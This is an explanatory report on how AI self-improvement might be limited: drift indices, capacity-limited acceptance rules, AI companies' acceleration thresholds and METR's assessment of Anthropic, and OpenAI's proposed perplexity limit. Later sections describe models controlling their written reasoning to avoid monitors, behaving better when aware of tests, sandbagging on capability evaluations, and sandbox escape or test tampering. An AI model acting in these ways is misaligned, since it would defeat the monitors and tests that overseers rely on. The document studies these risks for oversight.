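If the four changes are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the index is 0.385. The system stops when the index passes 0.44, a threshold that was set using 18 calibration tasks and people's judgements of which answers had drifted. It also stops if an answer violates all its constraints, if quality seems likely to fall, or if improvement stalls for three cycles. Comparing every answer with the first one prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed, as a baseline comparison does for medical models.

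In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model worked on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in tests of truthfulness. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. The drift index trended upwards on 68 tasks and was flat or falling on 121. On average, it rose early, levelled off after three to five cycles and stayed below the threshold.

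This is weak evidence that the limit prevented harmful drift. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the model without the safeguards, so the index might have stayed low anyway. They also give conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles. The system revised its answers rather than itself. The prompts for those revisions drew on the drift measurements, so the index helped shape the answers it was used to evaluate.

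The index also measures change rather than harm. Correcting a badly wrong answer can move the index a lot, while adding one false sentence may barely move it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first answer reflects bad goals, staying close to it preserves them.

### Keeping the system able to learn

Drift can also make a system worse at learning from data. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) looked for a limit that would prevent this no matter how the system changes itself. Their limit applies to capacity, roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

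A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that flag every payment above some amount have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or ignore a single payment but cannot flag the smaller of two different payments while ignoring the larger. Rules that flag payments between two amounts have a VC dimension of 2, because they cannot flag the smallest and largest of three payments while ignoring the middle one. If a family can fit any labels at all, a perfect fit to past data gives no assurance about new data.

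A distribution-free guarantee promises that a certain number of examples will be enough wherever the data come from. With high probability, the learned rule will then be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the family. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the required number is

(K + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where K is the capacity, ε the tolerated error and δ the chance of failure. With ε and δ both at 5%, a capacity of 10 needs about 5,200 examples and a capacity of 1,000 needs about 400,000.

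According to the theorem, this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if a single finite limit covers the capacity of every model family the system could reach. One sample size is then enough for all of them. Without such a limit, the system can reach a family that needs more samples, whatever sample size is chosen. A finite capacity for each version is not enough, because capacities of 1, 2, 3 and so on are all finite but have no common limit.

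The proof also assumes that all the reachable rules fit into one reference family of limited capacity, fixed in advance. Capping the capacity of each version separately would not prevent memorisation. A family with only one rule has a capacity of 0, but a system that could choose any such family after seeing the data could memorise every example.

### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. A candidate replaces the incumbent only if:

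- its error on separate validation data is lower by at least 2e + τ;
- it belongs to the reference family, whose capacity limit K depends on the amount of training data.

Here e is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any model in the reference family, and τ is the improvement the designer requires. In the worst case, the candidate's true error is e higher than measured and the incumbent's is e lower, so a measured improvement of 2e + τ guarantees a true improvement of at least τ.

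Because e covers the whole family, the system can reuse validation data for any number of candidates, provided the designer fixed the family and both thresholds before seeing the data. The statistical gates, by contrast, need fresh samples or a correction for reuse. The rule also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 40%, the best model in the family has an error of 30%, and τ is 1 point, the system can accept at most ten changes.

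The drawback is that the first gate is hard to pass. With 10,000 validation examples and a capacity of 10, e is about 3.6 points (again leaving out constants), so a candidate needs a measured lead of more than 7 points. With a capacity of 1,000, it would need a lead of more than 63 points.

In a numerical experiment, the two-gate system accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. A system that kept expanding its capacity ended at 0.409. The systems differed in their rules for accepting changes as well as in their capacity limits, so the limits may not explain the whole difference in loss.

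A second experiment kept the model family fixed and let the system change how it trained. For this case, Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, the expected gap between true and training error is at most proportional to the sum of all the step sizes divided by the number of training examples. In the experiment, stopping when the step sizes reached a preset total kept the gap small, while further training widened it. Unlike the step limits in most reinforcement learning, this rule limits the total, so taking twice as many steps of half the size uses up the same allowance.

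### What a capacity limit leaves open

Large neural networks often do well on new data even when their capacity is far too high for a distribution-free guarantee to apply, so losing the guarantee does not mean that learning will fail. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up when a system expands itself hundreds of times. That is plausible, but their small experiments do not show that large models behave this way.

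The limit is also hard to apply to a coding agent. The rules that programs of at most L bits can express have a VC dimension of at most L, so capping the size of the code caps capacity. But 100 kilobytes of code allow a capacity of up to 800,000, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its best agents on only 200 tasks, so the bound gives no useful guarantee about performance on new tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking simpler stand-ins, such as the number of parameters or the size of an agent's tool library. They note that changes to several parts of a system can combine to raise capacity much faster than one would expect from separate limits.

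Like the statistical gates, the theorem assumes that the data keep coming from the same source. The customer-service agent would break this assumption if its refunds encouraged more people to ask for them.

A capacity limit does not restrict the system's goals. For example, "Offer a refund whenever a customer seems unhappy" is a very simple rule, so if the validation score came from customer ratings, it could pass both gates and still cost the company money on every unreasonable claim.

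## AI companies' thresholds for faster AI research

A statistical gate can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same questions, but nobody can do this for a whole company, because its staff, models and computing budget all change together. AI companies instead watch their overall pace of research. Their safety frameworks, which are public policies for responding as their models become more dangerous, include tests of whether AI has sped up research past a set threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold.

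### What the companies measure

| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Observed or projected progress in one year equal to two years at the average pace of 2018–2024 | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Stronger security, and a pause in training if Anthropic could not provide it |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | "Dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", observed or expected, which Anthropic compares with a factor of 2 | Anthropic's leadership | Risk assessment and publication, with no automatic stop |
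| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Tighter security |
| The same, "Critical" | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months | As above | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
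| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model, or a model that can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's 2025 policy measured progress in effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²). OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks.

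These limits are far apart. A company working at three times its 2024 pace would be past a factor of 2 but well short of OpenAI's factor of 5. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's limit gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example and covered any model that could cause such a speed-up. The September version dropped the number and the baseline years, so an outsider can no longer tell where the limit lies. Its acceleration test also applies only once the speed-up has happened.

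### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free during the work.

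METR's list of what it saw, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- records of training compute and of gains in algorithmic efficiency;
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

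To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer, unreleased models.

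| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It may also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

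METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that readers cannot see, and some of the team disagreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers' work. METR could disclose only that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

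### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's threshold concerns progress attributable to AI, so the cause of the speed-up matters as well as its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

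If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest calculation AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, just under a factor of 2. At the same 80% share, a total of 2.5 would give 2.2, and METR's plausible totals of 1.3 and 3 would give about 1.2 and 2.6. Whether Anthropic had crossed a factor of 2 therefore depends on the total increase in pace and AI's share of it, and nobody knows either number well.

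One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try many more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls little weight. Even when setup is faster, researchers may still have to wait for training runs, and experiments may fail.

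Other measures of personal productivity have similar problems. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overrate such gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

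Critics at rival companies, speaking for themselves, were less convinced by METR's assessment. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some objected to its lack of rigour, which was largely due to the redactions. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of that objection, because companies also use computing power to run experiments and agents.

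### A threshold met in advance

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence than before. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling.

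Anthropic was less sure of this in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

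In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

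Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe this risk to investors. A few days before METR's assessment appeared, it disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

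The 2025 policy had already covered projected progress, so the distinction between expected and observed acceleration was not new. The distinction let Anthropic act without first settling whether its current models had doubled the pace, but it left the dispute about July unresolved. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, had concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

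A trigger based on expected speed-up is more useful when the response takes time to prepare, because a company that needs six months to strengthen its security has to start six months before the danger arrives. Its weakness is that it relies on a forecast. Thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and a trigger based on that forecast would not have gone off.

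Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, meeting the threshold would have required the company to have much stronger security, and to pause training only if it could not provide it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company dropped its earlier promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Its remaining duties were mainly to plan safeguards, assess the risk and publish the results.

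ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement of 5 November by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. The company had set the threshold in advance but was still working out much of its response when it crossed that threshold.

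### Lag, noise and gaming

Measuring current progress as a multiple of past progress is the most direct way to detect acceleration, but it reacts slowly. If a company's pace doubled overnight and its test used average progress over the past 12 months, the measured factor would be 1.5 after six months and would reach 2 only after a full year. Averaging over a shorter period would make the test react faster, but it would include fewer models, making the result less reliable.

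Benchmarks add a further delay because progress on them reflects the work that went into a model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, points out that benchmark progress does not measure the model's own contribution to later progress. By the time a model's scores reveal a speed-up, the model may already be helping to build its successor. OpenAI's limit adds another delay by requiring the faster pace to last several months. At four weeks per generation, three months would allow three new generations.

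Publication takes time too. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July came out 113 days later. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in about seven months.

Noise makes it unclear when a company has crossed its limit. With an estimate of 1.9 and a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, there are at least three possible answers for a threshold of 2:

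| Rule for triggering the response | Has the company crossed? |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | No, narrowly |
| The whole interval is above 2 | No |
| Any part of the interval is above 2 | Yes |

If the interval kept the same proportions, the best estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2. Requiring this much certainty favours continuing as before. For an early warning, it makes more sense for the company to act when it can no longer rule out a crossing, provided the burden of the first response is small enough to make false alarms tolerable.

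The meaning of a factor of 2 also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the company's 2025 policy used 2018–2024. A baseline that moves forward each year would be worse, because a company could speed up by a factor of 1.9 every year without ever reaching 2. After three years it would be moving almost seven times as fast. Only a fixed baseline stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, as with updates to medical models.

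Without falsifying anything, a company can influence the result by choosing which benchmarks and models to include. Releasing models more often can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, checks for this effect by drawing a line between successive record scores instead of holding each score constant until the next release.

A rule that counts only AI's contribution leaves still more room for judgement. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, the company attributed the gain to human research. That may well have been correct, but outsiders can't check it without internal records.

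A threshold based on what an AI can do gives earlier warning, since a company can test for the ability before its research speeds up. But such tests soon become too easy. Ai.rud.is notes that the best task tests behind Anthropic's August report had reached their ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length more than triples in the six months covered by one risk report.

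Choosing full automation as the task has the opposite problem, because research can speed up long before people become unnecessary. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full AI autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share Claude leads, which is level AL4, rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% six months later. No area had reached AL5, so a test for full automation would have missed this change. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation.

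An overall judgement about risk lets a company consider all this evidence, including facts that fit no formula, but it also lets the company favour the evidence it prefers. METR's May review found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an employee survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

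The August report shows why a judgement about risk should not replace a measured limit. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought the pace might have crossed the warning line. A company that reports only its view of the risk can leave out this warning about pace, which gives others time to prepare.

### Companies as judges of their own limits

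The companies choose the thresholds, collect most of the evidence and decide when they have crossed them. They can also change the thresholds as they approach them, so the thresholds offer little protection. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause nine months before it met its acceleration threshold, and Google DeepMind removed its numerical example seven months after publishing it. Neither change proves bad faith, since a company may learn that an old measure was poor.

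Some frameworks also allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI's 2025 text permits this if the company confirms that the rival has done so, announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic included a similar exception in its 2025 policy, arguing that its contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

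The companies defend these exceptions by arguing that a careful developer gains nothing by stopping while others continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument for the February 2026 policy, saying that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while competitors raced ahead. The worry is reasonable for a company acting alone, but if every company reasons this way, one careless developer can cause all the others to loosen their limits. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival slows this loosening but does not prevent it, because a company can be safer than the least careful developer and still be unsafe.

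Critics also doubt that Anthropic means what it says. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quoted the former White House AI adviser David Sacks accusing the company of warning about disaster and then racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal rhetoric that required no sacrifice ahead of the share sale. Anthropic's disclosures in November are some evidence against that view, since a company about to sell shares had little to gain from telling regulators and investors that it had met a danger threshold, but they do not show that it would accept a costly limit.

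McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so increase the danger. This argument is somewhat persuasive for technical methods, but less so for a single number such as the central estimate in the private August report, which would reveal little about how to go faster. Thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena the full report. McCandlish pointed instead to Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in the company.

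Comparable figures from other companies would also help. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas. The exceptions depend on whether a rival has gone ahead, which outsiders cannot confirm without such figures.

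### Looking at how the loop is arranged

An outside body could base the limit on something other than speed. In December 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, began a series on recursive self-improvement with Jackson's article *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to distinguish this from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

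This kind of threshold would depend on how people and AI systems share the work. It might apply, for example, when a system can choose its own experiments, change the tests used to evaluate its successor, or start a training run without a person's approval. An inspector could check these permissions in logs and access rules without knowing how fast the company is improving. The threshold would require no confidence interval or historical baseline and could take effect before any speed-up appeared.

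Formal authority to stop an AI agent is little evidence of real control, because the person who holds it may never see the decision that matters. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000, while about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

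A rule about configurations could also miss the acceleration that METR found. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions fully autonomously. An inspector who checked only for systems working without people could have approved this arrangement while the pace of progress doubled.

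## A capability limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This would limit capability itself, which rules about pace or working arrangements do not. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

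### Who sets the limits, and on what evidence

Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI system if it became far more intelligent than they are. They would raise the limits on AI capability as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. They think society has to decide how far AI should surpass people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, companies would agree on the standards among themselves, with no specific role for governments.

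The evidence for the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning people's ability to oversee what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the underlying idea on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A company without the required evidence would have to stay below the limit.

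The proposal is still far from a working rule, because Altman and Brockman specify what to measure and how to respond but not where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that found similar gaps in Pachocki's version. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. OpenAI favors a joint standard, arguing that a company that slows down alone, as OpenAI says it did in September, cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing too.

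### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the ith correct token, and N is the number of tokens. A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. The perplexity is also 8 if half the correct tokens have a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, because the formula averages logarithms. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

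Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In base 2, the loss is the average number of bits needed to store each token when the model is used to compress the text, so a perplexity of 8 means 3 bits per token. This is why Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. His figures come from predicting OpenAI's internal code. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

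| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

### A reading before the model is in use

Companies first pretrain a language model to predict a very large body of text, then train it, especially with reinforcement learning, to solve problems and carry out tasks. A company can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has worked as an agent or helped any researchers. Because loss usually falls smoothly as computing power grows, the company can also use small training runs to estimate the final loss of a large one, and stop before reaching a limit.

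A continuous scale also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report. A limit at that level would have allowed most of them.

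Pretraining research is also part of the self-improvement loop. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a burst of better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring to keep up. He attributes most of the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

Deciding where on the scale to set a limit is much harder. Nobody predicted that important mathematical results would start at about 0.76, and Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The scale also has an unknown floor, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. Equal falls in log-perplexity may therefore allow very different gains in ability.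 Log-perplexity also does not measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool. To show what it misses, he compared it with AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

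| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The missing gains come from reinforcement learning. In *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, Dwarkesh explains that the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward, for example for a program that passes a test. If this training raises the success rate on a kind of problem from 1% to 60%, the perplexity reading stays the same because the company measured it before reinforcement learning began. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its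 perplexity.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on Pachocki's graph, although almost three years separate them. A perplexity limit would barely have registered the arrival of reasoning models. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would face this problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, found that two teams with the same computing budget can end up with very different models after further training.

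A ceiling on pretraining would still limit reinforcement learning somewhat, because a model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from. An attempt with a 1% chance of success provides at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the chance is 50%. But OpenAI's o3 scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, so a company could make a lot of progress while staying below such a ceiling.

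### Making a strong model look weak

Companies currently want low perplexity, but under a perplexity limit, a company would gain by getting a high reading from a capable model. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the training set-up and the test format can both change the measured perplexity.

The choice of tokens, for example, can change a model's perplexity without changing how well it predicts. If a model needs 600 bits to store a passage of 1,200 bytes, dividing the passage into 300 tokens gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. Dividing it into 200 longer tokens gives 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which gives 0.5 in both cases. Microsoft has also made a direct comparison by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokens. It reported a log-perplexity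 of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Measuring in bits per byte would not stop a company from tailoring its training data. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had seen too little code for their scores on code to reflect their general ability. A company could cause this on purpose by leaving out text that resembles the test, then teach the missing skills in a later stage. An outside examiner could make this harder by choosing many kinds of text and keeping them secret. Outsiders cannot currently check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code.

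### A push toward reinforcement learning

If a limit stops pretraining at a certain loss, companies have a reason to use their remaining computing power on whatever the limit does not cover. Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, such as errors in a reward model.

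Kaplan supports this with the automated misalignment scores in Anthropic's recent model documentation, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because there are only four models and they may differ in more than size. Kaplan cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which could make them look better behaved than they are.

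Kaplan concedes that larger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models could. Both abilities make models harder to monitor, a risk that OpenAI's first threshold is meant to address. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test, if they improve the separate monitoring models as quickly as the models being monitored.

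OpenAI already has a partial check on the stage that perplexity misses. In September, Altman said the company now writes a safety case, a documented argument that a step is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to raise capabilities substantially (*'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, The Free Press Journal). Altman and Brockman also want to use perplexity together with other evaluations. Kaplan's argument is therefore convincing against a limit on perplexity alone, but not against using perplexity as one of several measures.

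### Testing the finished model

Kaplan would rather combine several restraints. Companies would measure finished models with an index such as AECI, test directly whether the models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also wait before using a new model to build its successor, and outside auditors would work inside the companies.

An index of finished models would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but it gives a later warning because the model already exists by the time anyone can test it. A model that recognises the test might also deliberately underperform, which is less of a concern when a base model is only predicting text.

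Direct tests of evasion most closely measure the danger, but they are hard to turn into a cutoff. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But a correct ranking isn't enough to set a safety limit, because the least dangerous model may still be too dangerous.

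Anthropic's earlier proposals do not fill this gap. In September it suggested tracking the share of research that Claude leads, the oversight of its agents and the use of computing power. It reported that safety work used 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Such figures help outsiders judge how a company works, but a company could keep them all steady while its models became much more capable.

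Perplexity is probably best used to trigger an early pause. The company would pause a pretraining run when it reached an agreed value, and tests of a model that has also had reinforcement learning would determine whether the run may continue. More tests would be needed during later reinforcement learning, when perplexity no longer reflects capability gains. Someone also needs the power to enforce the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training, while OpenAI's plan relies on companies to keep an agreement with their rivals.

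### Limits on level and limits on speed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a different kind of limit, an agreement to keep the growth of AI capability below a certain rate per year. OpenAI also thought that projects above some threshold would eventually need an international authority to inspect them.

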